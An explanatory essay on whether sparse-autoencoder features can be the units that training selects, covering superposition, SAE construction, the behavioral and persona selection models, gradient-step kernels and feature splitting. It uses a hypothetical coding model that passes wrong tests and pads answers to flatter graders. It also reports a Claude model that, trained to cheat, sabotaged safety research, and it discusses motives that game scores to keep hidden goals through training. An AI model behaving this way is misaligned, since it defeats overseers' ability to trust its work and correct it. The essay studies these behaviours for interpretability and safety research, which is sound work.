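# Dictionary features as units that training selects: splitting, absorption, reconstruction error and seed dependence

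## What dictionary features are and what training would have to act on

A large language model turns each token it reads (a word or a piece of a word) into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. Since about 2023, interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such models, have used a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break these lists into thousands of components, or features. People can often name what a feature represents, such as apostrophes, legal terms or Albert Einstein. The full list of features an SAE learns is called a dictionary. Meanwhile, writers on AI safety have developed accounts of how a model acquires its motives, in which training strengthens some dispositions inside the model and weakens others, but they say little about what those dispositions physically consist of. Dictionary features look like candidates,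 but whether they are good ones depends on how stable, complete and unique they are.

Suppose developers train a coding model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task, a scoring procedure gives the result a numerical reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. The reward is the number of tests the code passes plus a mark from a second model that grades the answer. After enough training, the model tends to act to raise the evaluator's score. It writes code to pass a test even when the test is wrong, and when the prompt mentions a grader, it pads its explanation with material that graders mark highly. An analyst then searches a dictionary, finds an entry that is active on text about grading and marks, sees that the entry is more active in the trained model than in the original, and reports that training "strengthened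 that feature".

That is three claims rather than the measurement it sounds like. The first is about a tendency, the second is about a dictionary entry, and the third is that training acted on the tendency through the entry.

### Directions and superposition

An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer. It is a vector with one dimension per entry. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied Pythia-70M, a small research model whose main activations have 512 entries. Individual entries mostly don't carry one concept each. Single neurons in language models tend to respond to several unrelated things, a property that researchers call polysemanticity.

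Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argued for a different picture, in which a concept corresponds to a direction in the space and only occasionally to a single neuron. Part of their support was an old result about word vectors: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out near "queen". On this picture an activation x is a weighted sum of directions,

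x = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + …

where each g is the direction for some property of the input and each a says how strongly that property is present. Only this last step is linear. Whether a prompt mentions a grader can be as tangled a function of the text as one likes; the claim is that the result, once computed, sits along a line.

A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. A model can use these directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap slightly, an active feature also registers weakly as many others. This interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

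Elhage and colleagues observed this in very small networks that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, a network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

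*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a still smaller example, in which two independent features, each present with probability p, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads positive h as f₁ and negative h as f₂ fails only when both are present, because h is then zero. It explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are. How strongly a feature is present is therefore defined only relative to a decoder. During training, any change that increases h, whatever the reason for it, raises the reading of f₁ and lowers the reading of f₂.

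The definition of a feature remains unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not commit to it. The literature also uses "feature" both for something in the model and for something in the analyst's dictionary. This causes confusion, so it is safer to use two terms. An *underlying feature* is a property that the model represents, whether or not any tool has found it. A *latent* is one entry in a dictionary.

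### How an SAE makes a dictionary

Cunningham and colleagues state the assumption behind SAEs, that every activation is a sparse sum of unknown directions (the g's above). They look for a dictionary in which each unknown direction has a close match, but nobody has a list of the true directions to check it against.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation x into a list f of latent values, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximate activation x̂:

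f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of the matrix W_enc holds the pattern that switches one latent on. The function σ leaves no value negative and sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec holds the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its value, and the b terms are constant offsets. If the grading latent has the value 3 on some token, x̂ contains three times the grading direction. Training then adjusts the two matrices and the offsets to minimise

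L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The squared error rewards faithful reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty on using many latents at once, and a larger λ buys more sparsity at the price of more error. (Some variants add a small extra term to revive latents that never switch on.)

The variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The L1 form penalizes the sum of the latent values, which keeps most latents off but also shrinks the values of those that stay on. TopK uses no such penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each token. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero, and penalizes the number of latents that stay on.

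The analyst chooses the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues used eight dictionaries for a single layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and each is a legitimate description of the same activations. In every dictionary, an average of between 35 and 44 latents were active per token.

The loss has no term for the model's subsequent behaviour. Training favours latents that help reconstruct activations sparsely across a large body of text. It therefore gives almost no weight to a direction that matters a great deal to one rare behaviour but has little effect on the average squared error.

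Researchers name latents after the dictionary has been trained. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of it. The model then uses that description to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and the latent's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Their first five latents in one layer of Pythia-70M scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The one that scored 0.19 was described as "legal terms and court case references". These were early dictionaries, and their scores still beat those of the other decompositions they tried, at least in the earlier layers. But a name such as "the evaluator's score" is a hypothesis about when a latent is active, and such hypotheses are sometimes poor.

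Changing latents does affect a model's behaviour to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues took sentences in which a model must name the person who receives something ("Alice gave a snack to …") and copied in latent values from a version of the sentence with a different name. This moved the model's predictions toward those for the other sentence, and required fewer edits than using principal components, a standard way to decompose data that does not aim for sparsity.

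A transcoder has the same encoder, sparse list and decoder as an SAE, but it takes a layer's input and learns to predict the layer's *output*. Its loss is ‖y − ŷ‖² plus the sparsity penalty, where y is the layer's actual output and ŷ is the prediction. Each transcoder latent describes part of what the layer does to its input. This is closer to the kind of thing that training alters than what an SAE latent describes, which is what is present at one point in the model.

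### Dispositions, and two accounts of their selection

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way when certain conditions hold. A glass is fragile even while it sits on the shelf, and the hypothetical coding model is disposed to act for the evaluator's score even while it translates a poem with no evaluator present. Selection is the strengthening or weakening of something in the model *because of* the behaviour it produces in training. If the training tasks often mention graders, the model may come to represent grading more strongly even though that representation never led to reward, and this would not count as selection.

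The behavioral selection model is an attempt to predict a system's motives from what its training rewards. In this model, training selects "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the system that influence its actions, often only in certain contexts. A robot might contain a pattern that makes it reach for rubbish whenever rubbish appears in the middle of its view. If reaching brings reward, reinforcement learning increases the influence of whatever circuitry led to it.

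Influence here means counterfactual responsibility, and the model comes with a suggestion for measuring it. Remove the pattern, and see how far the probabilities of the system's actions move:

influence(pattern, context) = KL(actions without the pattern ‖ actions with it)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training has selected a pattern if removing the pattern makes more difference after training than it did before.

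A causal graph can be used to predict which patterns will gain influence during training. For the coding model, it runs from actions to tests passed and to the grader's mark, from those to reward, and from reward to influence over later behaviour. A pattern does well if the actions it favours lead through the graph to its own reinforcement. Several different motives meet this condition equally well. The model might have a high score as its final goal. It might have a different long-term goal and seek a high score to get through training with that goal intact. Or it might have a loose collection of habits, such as satisfying the tests and flattering the grader, that happen to produce the same conduct. All of these could earn identical reward in training and then lead to different behaviour in deployment, so proponents of this approach stress that observing a system game its tests is different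 from knowing why it does so.

The behavioral selection model, by design, does not specify which physical unit training selects. Describing a system's motive in this model is a way to predict what the system does with its inputs, and does not assume that any internal mechanism corresponds to that motive. The model's proponents say that "removing a pattern" could mean, for example, deleting some weights or a direction in activation space, but they warn that such operations may not correspond to anything meaningful. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which may matter more to an advanced system's motives than reward does.

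It isn't clear that the question can stay open, though. Reward doesn't separate the rival motives, so the model has to rely on other considerations, such as simplicity. Training may favor a general drive for score because it takes fewer parameters to encode than a long list of habits. This is a claim about physical implementation, because counting parameters requires knowing which ones belong to which pattern.

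The persona selection model has a much larger unit. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe it in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, a model first learns to predict text, and to do this well it has to simulate the people and characters who appear in the text, which they call personas. Later training works on one of these personas, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when it answers a user.

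*The persona selection model* formally describes training in a Bayesian form. The first stage gives the model a distribution over possible Assistants, such as helpful, rude or manipulative ones. Each later training example, an input x with an output y, is evidence about which Assistant is the right one. A hypothesis gains weight if its Assistant would have answered x with y, and loses weight otherwise. The result is still a distribution, so the current conversation continues to affect which Assistant appears, and there need not be a single coherent character.

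The coding model is the kind of case this theory covers. Anthropic's short summary of the theory, *The persona selection model*, reports that when the company trained Claude to cheat on programming tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a wish for world domination. The proposed explanation is that cheating is evidence of a subversive or malicious character, so training the model to cheat also brings out that character's other traits. When the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, the wider misbehaviour went away, although the cheating itself was the same. If this explanation is right, "acts for the evaluator's score" is one of a group of traits that training selected together.

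Marks and colleagues leave open what a persona is made of. In one view they describe, "persona submodules" in the network supply all of its goal-directed behaviour. Another adds a simple routing mechanism that picks which persona to enact, and in a third the underlying network has goals of its own behind the character. They cite evidence from dictionaries, including latents in OpenAI's GPT-4o that track a misaligned character. They also report that a direction for "evil" breaks down into latents for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which suggests that a persona corresponds to many latents. They worry about a streetlight effect, because the structures that a model carries over from its first stage of training may be the easiest to interpret, and researchers would then find mostly those.

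### From a latent to a disposition

A latent's value describes one activation on one token. The grading latent may be at zero when the prompt doesn't mention graders, even though the model is just as disposed to chase the score, so the value cannot be the disposition. If anything about a latent is lasting and conditional, it is how the model's weights produce the direction in some circumstances and then turn it into action. The encoder and decoder don't qualify, because they belong to the SAE and training the language model doesn't change them.

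This makes "training strengthened that feature" ambiguous. The model may now produce the grading direction more often or more strongly, later layers may respond more to the same amount of it, or the direction may have turned slightly, so that the old latent captures more or less of it than before. A rise in the latent's average value could come from the first change or from the direction turning toward the encoder's pattern. If training changed only how later layers respond, a latent in an earlier layer could show no change on the same text even though the model's behavior changed completely.

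A latent can also detect a topic without driving the related behaviour. One that activates on text about marks and examiners would activate on an essay about the imperial Chinese civil service, even in a model that does not chase scores. To represent a disposition to chase scores, the latent must be on when the triggering conditions hold and off, or at least idle, when they do not. It must also help cause the behaviour, so that suppressing it makes score-chasing rarer and adding it makes score-chasing more common. These conditions must hold even in situations the analyst never examined, since the disposition covers those too.

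Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a six-level scale, and a disposition claim belongs at the fifth or sixth level. At the first level, some decoder can extract a little information about the property from the activations. A third-level claim identifies the direction itself. At the fifth level, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway that the analyst claims, and at the sixth, the account correctly predicts the results of interventions not used to construct it. A latent with a plausible name and a high description score is still near the bottom of the scale, because the model might not use what the description picks out.

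Some latents partly qualify as dispositions. Marks and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic in which adding the direction of a latent for sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm to a running model's activations (a technique called steering) brought out the corresponding behaviour. This is good evidence that those directions can cause the behaviour, but half of what makes something a disposition is when it becomes active, and the steering results don't yet show when the model would activate these directions without steering.

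### Four requirements for a unit of selection

Suppose the grading latent clears all of that. One can still ask whether it is the *thing selected*, or only a convenient label for part of it. Leask and colleagues have a term for what many researchers hoped SAEs would deliver, canonical units, by which they mean a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller ones). They had in mind units for explaining what a network computes. Adapted to training, their definition yields the first three of these requirements, and selection itself adds the fourth:

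1. The unit is the same unit under another reasonable dictionary.
2. It is not a bundle of smaller units.
3. The whole set of units leaves out nothing that matters to behaviour.
4. Training can change the unit without changing its rivals, the other units that would earn the same reward.

Suppose a colleague of the analyst trains another dictionary on the same layer, with twice as many latents or with the same number from a different random start, and it contains no grading latent. The model and its training history are the same, so "that feature" referred to something about the analyst's dictionary, and a theory of motives cannot rest on it.

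A latent that bundles several concerns can hide what training changed. The grading latent, for example, might combine concern for tests with concern for the grader's approval. Training could raise one and lower the other while the latent's average barely changed. Still, a bundle whose parts always move together under training would work well as a unit of selection, and the persona selection model requires such bundles. Divisibility therefore counts against a latent only to the extent that training can change the parts separately. Leask and colleagues had reason to be stricter because they wanted building blocks for explanation.

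Completeness is a property of the whole set of latents. It matters here because a missing unit tends to be correlated with latents that are in the dictionary. If the mechanism driving the score-chasing lies in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, the analyst will see a correlated latent rise and attribute the score-chasing to it. For the purposes of selection, the set only has to capture what affects behaviour, not everything the model represents, but nobody can know in advance what that includes.

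Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size provides a unique and complete set of atomic features, and they advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task. That advice is sensible for many tasks, but it is less helpful for identifying what training selected, because the model was trained before the analyst chose a dictionary size.

The fourth requirement comes from outside interpretability. On most programming tasks, a wish to help the user and a wish for a high score lead to the same code, so both earn the reward. Training can favour one over the other only if some update to the weights strengthens one and leaves the other roughly unchanged. When two features share a single number, as in the example from Shi and colleagues, no change to that number can do this, and the same may be true of the traits of a persona. How often real networks allow such an update depends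 on what one training step does to many overlapping directions at once.

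## How a gradient step changes features

A training step computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This calculation doesn't involve SAE latents, and the SAE may not even exist yet. An analyst introduces features afterwards, by comparing activations from before and after training and describing the difference with a dictionary.

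*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) follows this order. It fine-tunes a small Gemma model separately on four tasks, finds the main directions in which the activations drifted, and then looks up those directions in SAEs trained to reconstruct the original model's activations. The SAEs stay frozen, so any change in a latent's value must come from the language model. Freezing them is sensible, but it doesn't settle which description of a drift is right, because the SAEs come in three sizes (16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents) and each size gives its own list of candidate latents for the same drift.

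### The change in an activation

From here on, x is an input text and h(x) is the activation it produces at one chosen layer (the SAE formulas above called this activation x). Suppose the model takes one training step on a different input, x′. Only the weights before the layer can change h, so let θ stand for those. They affect the loss on x′ by way of h(x′), and the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient of the loss with respect to them:

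∇L = J(x′)ᵀ g(x′)

Here g(x′) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, a vector that points the way the activation would have to move to raise the loss fastest. J(x′) is a table of derivatives with one row per activation entry and one column per weight. Each cell holds the amount by which that entry changes per unit of change in that weight. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, scaled by a learning rate η:

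Δθ = −η J(x′)ᵀ g(x′)

The same weights also produce the activation on x. For a small step, h(x) changes by about J(x)Δθ, so

Δh(x) ≈ −η J(x) J(x′)ᵀ g(x′)

A text has an activation at every token, so strictly the right-hand side is a sum over the tokens of x′. The product J(x)J(x′)ᵀ is a square matrix, 512 by 512 for Pythia-70M, that converts a push on the activation at x′ into a movement of the activation at x. Researchers call the same product the empirical neural tangent kernel when it is computed for a model's outputs, and "kernel" here refers to both versions. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives the output version and describes the kernel as the network's notion of similarity, which can change during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to the fine-tuning of language models, including by reinforcement learning.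 Influence between two inputs is also mutual. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a symmetry of this kind for outputs, and for activations it follows from the formula, since swapping x and x′ only transposes the matrix.

Reinforcement learning fits the same formula. In its basic form, the loss on a sampled answer y is −A log π(y|x′), where π(y|x′) is the model's probability of y, and A, the advantage, is how far the reward for y exceeded the average for comparable answers. The reward enters g as a single multiplier. If y earned more than the average, a step against g makes y more likely. A wish to help the user and a wish for a high score may both have favoured y, and g does not show which was responsible.

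The formula describes plain gradient descent, but common optimisers rescale the gradient of each weight, which puts another matrix between J(x) and J(x′)ᵀ. The formula also omits terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) notes when applying the output version to over-refusal, a model's habit of declining harmless requests. These terms matter little for one small step. Over a whole run, the formula's accuracy depends on whether the kernel stays roughly fixed. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) finds that, in a very wide three-layer linear network, a first-order description fails for pre-training but holds for fine-tuning, because by then the model's outputs are nearly right and the derivative of the loss is small. This result gives less assurance about a long reinforcement learning run that teaches the model new behaviour.

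### The change in a latent

An active ReLU latent (one that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise) has the value f_i = w_i · h + b_i, where w_i is its row of the encoder. The offset b_i is fixed, so

Δf_i ≈ w_i · Δh

A latent at zero stays at zero unless the update pushes it over its threshold.

Latents with overlapping encoders tend to move together. Take two encoder rows of length 1 whose dot product is 0.8. An update of size 1 along the first row raises the first latent by 1 and the second by 0.8, even if raising the second does nothing to reduce the loss. An update along the difference between the rows would raise one latent and lower the other. Still, a rise in one latent is weak evidence that training acted on that latent and not on a neighbour.

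The formula also says how far an update travels. In the simplest case only the last weight matrix before the layer is trainable, and h(x) = W a(x), where a(x) is the activation one layer earlier. The kernel then shrinks to a single number:

Δh(x) ≈ −η (a(x) · a(x′)) g(x′)

An update made on a programming task changes the model's activations on a poem only to the extent that the task and the poem already produced similar activations one layer below. If the dot product of those lower-layer activations is zero, the coding model could learn to pursue high scores on programming tasks without any change in its activations on poems.

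Training can transfer more widely than developers want. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model on tasks that required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. The model then began asking needless follow-up questions in ordinary conversation, and the developers had to add penalties to stop it.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that transfer can also do damage, using a model built for the purpose. The researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, and it picked each one about half the time. "Alice" answers correctly when the prompt is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on label-A prompts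 only. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on label A but fell from 0.40 to zero on label B, although the questions were the same. A natural reading is that training made the model more likely to pick Alice, and that this change carried over to label-B prompts, which differ by one letter and which Alice refuses to answer.

The same gradient step also changes the weights after the layer, so a latent can gain influence without firing more strongly. Let d_i be the latent's decoder direction, and suppose later layers score an action by taking the dot product of the activation with a vector r. The latent then contributes f_i (r · d_i) to that score. If f_i stays at 3 while r · d_i rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the contribution rises from 0.3 to 1.5. If the action earned an above-average reward, a gradient step adds a positive multiple of the activation h(x′) to r. Every direction with a positive component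 in that activation then gains influence over the action, including directions that only reflect the subject of the task.

### One update under two dictionaries

In a layer with two dimensions, a training step might move the activation on some programming task from (2,2) to (3,3), so that Δh = (1,1). One analyst's dictionary has the atoms, or decoder directions, (1,0) and (0,1), which she has named "concern for passing tests" and "concern for the grader's approval". She reports that training strengthened two features by 1 each. A second analyst's dictionary has the same two atoms plus (1,1)/√2, which he has named "acts for the evaluator's score". A sparse encoder can reconstruct both activations from this third atom alone, with a value of 2.83 before the step and 4.24 after it, so he reports that training strengthened one feature by 1.41.

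Both reports describe the same weights and the same behaviour on every input. The first analyst says that training selected two motives, and the second says it selected one. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and steering would not show which analyst is right, because adding one unit of each of the first analyst's atoms is the same intervention as adding 1.41 units of the second's. The SAE's loss is lower with the single atom where it is available, since an L1 penalty on the activation (3,3) is proportional to 6 with two atoms and to 4.24 with one. But the loss is lower because the description of the activation is shorter, which is not evidence about what reward strengthened.

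A claim that training selected a feature is therefore a claim about both the update and the dictionary. The usual scores for dictionaries don't remove this dependence on the dictionary either. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Whether it matters that the description depends on the observer

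Biologists have several definitions of a species, and where they draw a gene's boundaries depends partly on what they want to explain, but this gives little reason to doubt that evolution acts on genes. Perhaps an analyst can likewise choose a dictionary, state which one it is, and proceed with the analysis.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, described changes in four language models using seven directions they chose themselves. They wrote prompts that embodied or contradicted traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and took the difference in average activation as the direction for each trait. They wanted to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. On training data not used for calibration, a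 monitor using the seven directions missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. It did better than monitors built on SAE features, random directions or principal components of the same changes.

But an alarm can work well without identifying what training changed. The seven directions overlap, and a single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance in the drift. Along that axis, harmlessness and helpfulness went down while power-seeking went up. Concluding from this that training "strengthened power-seeking" would repeat the first analyst's inference in the example above.

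Evolutionary biologists sometimes define a gene as a stretch of DNA short enough to pass intact through many generations. The boundaries are still partly a matter of choice, but that choice can be judged by prediction, because the current frequency of such a stretch, together with its effect on reproduction, helps to predict its later frequency. Latents so far lack a definition that can be tested this way. The same standard could be applied to training, where one description of an update is better than another if it predicts more accurately what further training will do.

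Two hypothetical models show how this could settle the disagreement between the analysts. Let the learning rate be 1, and let the kernel for the programming tasks be K₁ in the first model and K₂ in the second:

K₁ = [1 0; 0 1]

K₂ = [½ ½; ½ ½]

The first round of training rewards both tests and approval, so g = (−1,−1), and both models move by (1,1). The second round rewards only tests, so g = (−1,0). The first model moves by (1,0), as the two-feature description predicts. The second moves by (½,½) because its weights cannot raise concern for tests without also raising concern for approval, so the one-feature description fits it better. After the first round, the two models could not be distinguished by their activations. They differ in whether training can change one motive without changing the other, which is the last of the four requirements for a unit of selection.

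Perhaps, then, the units should come from the kernel itself. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tried this using the kernel's top eigenspaces, roughly the directions along which training moves a network most easily. In two small networks trained on modular addition, where researchers already know the algorithm, these directions lined up with the features the networks use. In a language model with 270 million parameters, they matched grammatical categories better than principal components of the activations did. This is encouraging, though parts of speech are very different from motives. The units would also still depend on an observer, who has to choose the texts on which to compute the kernel. And where all directions are equally easy to move along, as in the first hypothetical model, the kernel provides no basis for preferring one pair of axes to another.

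The most direct attempt to predict further training makes no use of internal features. Reflection AI had graders label behaviours in its model's answers and borrowed an equation from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a share π of answers, and its rewards lie s standard deviations above the alternatives, its log-odds L change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κη s π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. Behaviours with positive s spread, those with negative s die out, and those with s near zero stay where they were. The company measured π and s before training began, from a few dozen groups of scored answers, and fitted κη on one completed run. A companion equation for the reward itself then predicted how much each component of the reward would improve across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler predictor, the best score the starting model reaches when it gets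 several tries, managed 0.46. For behaviours the claim is weaker, namely that the equation predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. All of this is the company's own account of its own runs.

According to the report, the developers rewrote some of the example reasoning they used before reinforcement learning to make it more concise. The model's conversation scores at the start of reinforcement learning stayed the same, but they then rose much faster under an identical recipe. The starting scores alone therefore did not determine what training would do next, which suggests that examining the model's internals may still be necessary.

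### Motives as discrete competitors

Equations like Reflection AI's treat training as a contest between separate items, and some theoretical work puts motives in the place of behaviours. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a model contains several cognitive patterns, each with a share w_i of control over its actions. The shares come from adjustable scores (through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into proportions), and training changes each score at a rate proportional to

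w_i (r_i − R)

where r_i is the average reward the pattern earns and R is the average over all patterns. Suppose an aligned pattern and a misaligned one act alike in training, and a third pattern mostly fails. The first two earn equal rewards, so whichever starts with the larger share gains faster and pulls further ahead. Two runs can then look identical throughout training and behave differently in new situations.

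Because of the factor w_i, the predicted growth depends on how many competitors the analyst counts. Suppose a pattern for seeking high scores holds a share of 0.2, and an analyst splits it into two patterns, one for tests and one for approval, each with a share of 0.1 and the same reward. Each of the two scores then rises half as fast, and their combined share grows more slowly than the single pattern's would have. Barzdukas and colleagues could use a model of this form safely because they had put Alice and Bob there themselves, but for an ordinary model, nobody knows how many competitors to include.

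*Physics of RL*, a blog post that builds on the behavioral selection model, applies this way of thinking to reward-seeking. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two classes, according to whether the model reasoned about getting reward. In each training environment (a family of tasks with its own scoring), the expected reward is

R = p s + (1 − p) l

where p is now the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s is the average reward of such attempts, and l is the average reward of the rest, which rely on "local" skills suited to that environment. Training raises p when s is greater than l. It also improves s and l themselves, each in proportion to how often the model takes that route. Reward-seeking starts out rare. In a single environment it can still win, either because s begins ahead and l doesn't catch up in time, or because s improves unusually fast.

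The post's main hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose there are N similar environments, and each passes on a fraction c of its updates to every other. Then learning in any one of them speeds up by a factor of

1 + (N − 1)c

With 100 environments, reward-seeking reasoning with a c of 0.5 would spread about 50 times faster than in one environment, while local skills with a c of 0.01 would improve only about twice as fast. In the post's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, and the relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

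The result depends on the assumption about how well reward-seeking and local skills transfer between environments. In the simplest case that gives the scaling law, reward-seeking transfers well and local skills hardly transfer. In the more varied simulations, reward-seeking has to help on average and transfer at least as well as local skills. If reward-seeking didn't transfer, adding environments would not help it.

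In terms of the derivation above, c is a single positive number that stands in for the whole matrix J(x)J(x′)ᵀ. This assumes that a model uses the same routine to reason about the grader in every environment, so that an update which strengthens it on programming tasks also strengthens it on essays. But a model might have one routine for unit tests and an unrelated one for essay markers, in which case its values of p could be high everywhere while c was close to zero. The post lists treating reward-seeking as a single quantity among its "strong and unrealistic assumptions", along with the assumption that transfers add up. A reader pointed out in the comments that arithmetic generalises across environments too, so wide transfer isn't specific to reward-seeking.

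The post proposes to measure transfer directly. Researchers would fine-tune a language model until it sometimes reasons about reward, train it by reinforcement learning in one environment, and then check whether that reasoning had spread to the other environments more than the skills specific to the first environment had.

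## Features that split as the dictionary grows

Where a small dictionary has one broad latent, a larger one often has several narrow ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Because the number of latents that concern graders depends on the size of the dictionary, an analyst cannot use that count alone to tell whether a model reasons about graders with one routine or several.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, described splitting in a one-layer language model, whose 512 neurons they broke down with dictionaries of several sizes. The smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. In the middle dictionary, one latent fired mainly on the letters in such strings and another mainly on the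 digits. The third fired on base64 that encodes ordinary text, which the researchers recognized only after noticing its strong response to "ICAgICAg", base64 for six spaces. Together, the three seemed to cover everything that had activated the original latent.

The narrower latents also affected the model's predictions differently. The digit latent raised the probability of another digit less, because the model's tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower latent in a larger dictionary, for "the" in machine learning text, promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

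Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal list of features. Many of these "true features" would form tight clusters, and one latent in a small dictionary would represent a whole cluster. If so, a small dictionary would summarize a large one, and the choice of size would matter less than it seems. This would also suit a theory of selection, because one analyst's report that training strengthened the base64 latent would be consistent with another's that it strengthened the three narrower latents it splits into.

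### Stitching dictionaries together

The summary picture requires a larger dictionary to hold the same information as a smaller one, only more finely divided. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call SAE stitching. They used their eight GPT-2 dictionaries and two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

A stitched latent adds one more term to the smaller SAE's reconstruction. Suppose an activation contains 3 units of some direction. If the smaller SAE supplies none of them, adding a latent that supplies all 3 lowers the squared error from 9 to 0. If the smaller SAE already supplies all 3, adding the same latent brings the total to 6 and raises the squared error from 0 to 9. Latents that lower the error are *novel latents*, which carry information the smaller SAE lacked. Latents that raise it are *reconstruction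 latents*, which repeat information the smaller SAE already had.

There are too many combinations of latents to test them all this way, so for each latent in the larger dictionary, Leask and colleagues found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a latent as novel if this similarity was below 0.7 in GPT-2 or below 0.4 in Gemma. They chose both thresholds after seeing in the data that latents below them tended to improve the reconstruction. Reconstruction latents had to replace their counterparts instead of being added alongside them, so the researchers linked every pair above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole.

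With these two operations they could move in four steps from the dictionary of 768 latents to the one of 12,288. Adding the novel latents lowered the error and raised the number of latents active per token. Swapping the rest brought that number down again. (On average the swaps also lowered the error, although the appendix notes that individual swaps generally raised it.)

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary of 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The smaller dictionary's squared error is 3.29 on tokens where this latent is active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error differs much less, at 2.52 on those tokens and 2.23 elsewhere. Adding all 657 latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%.

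The small dictionary was an incomplete summary, so an analyst with only its 768 latents could easily miss a change in how a model represents "make sure". The largest may also be incomplete, since reconstruction error was still falling, from 1.21 to 1.14, as the dictionary grew from 49,152 to 98,304 latents.

### Taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents had high similarity to several latents in the smaller dictionary, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues suspected that these latents were combinations. To check, they trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction using about four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

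The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. Random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have had almost no common structure, so this shows a good deal of overlap between latents. The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe the latents and meta-latents. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, the same model had to pick that latent's description out of five. It succeeded for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. However, the four wrong answers described random latents, so a rough indication of the topic, such as "sports", would often have been enough to pick the right one.

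A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into meta-latents for sports, words starting with R, and Ireland, among others. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

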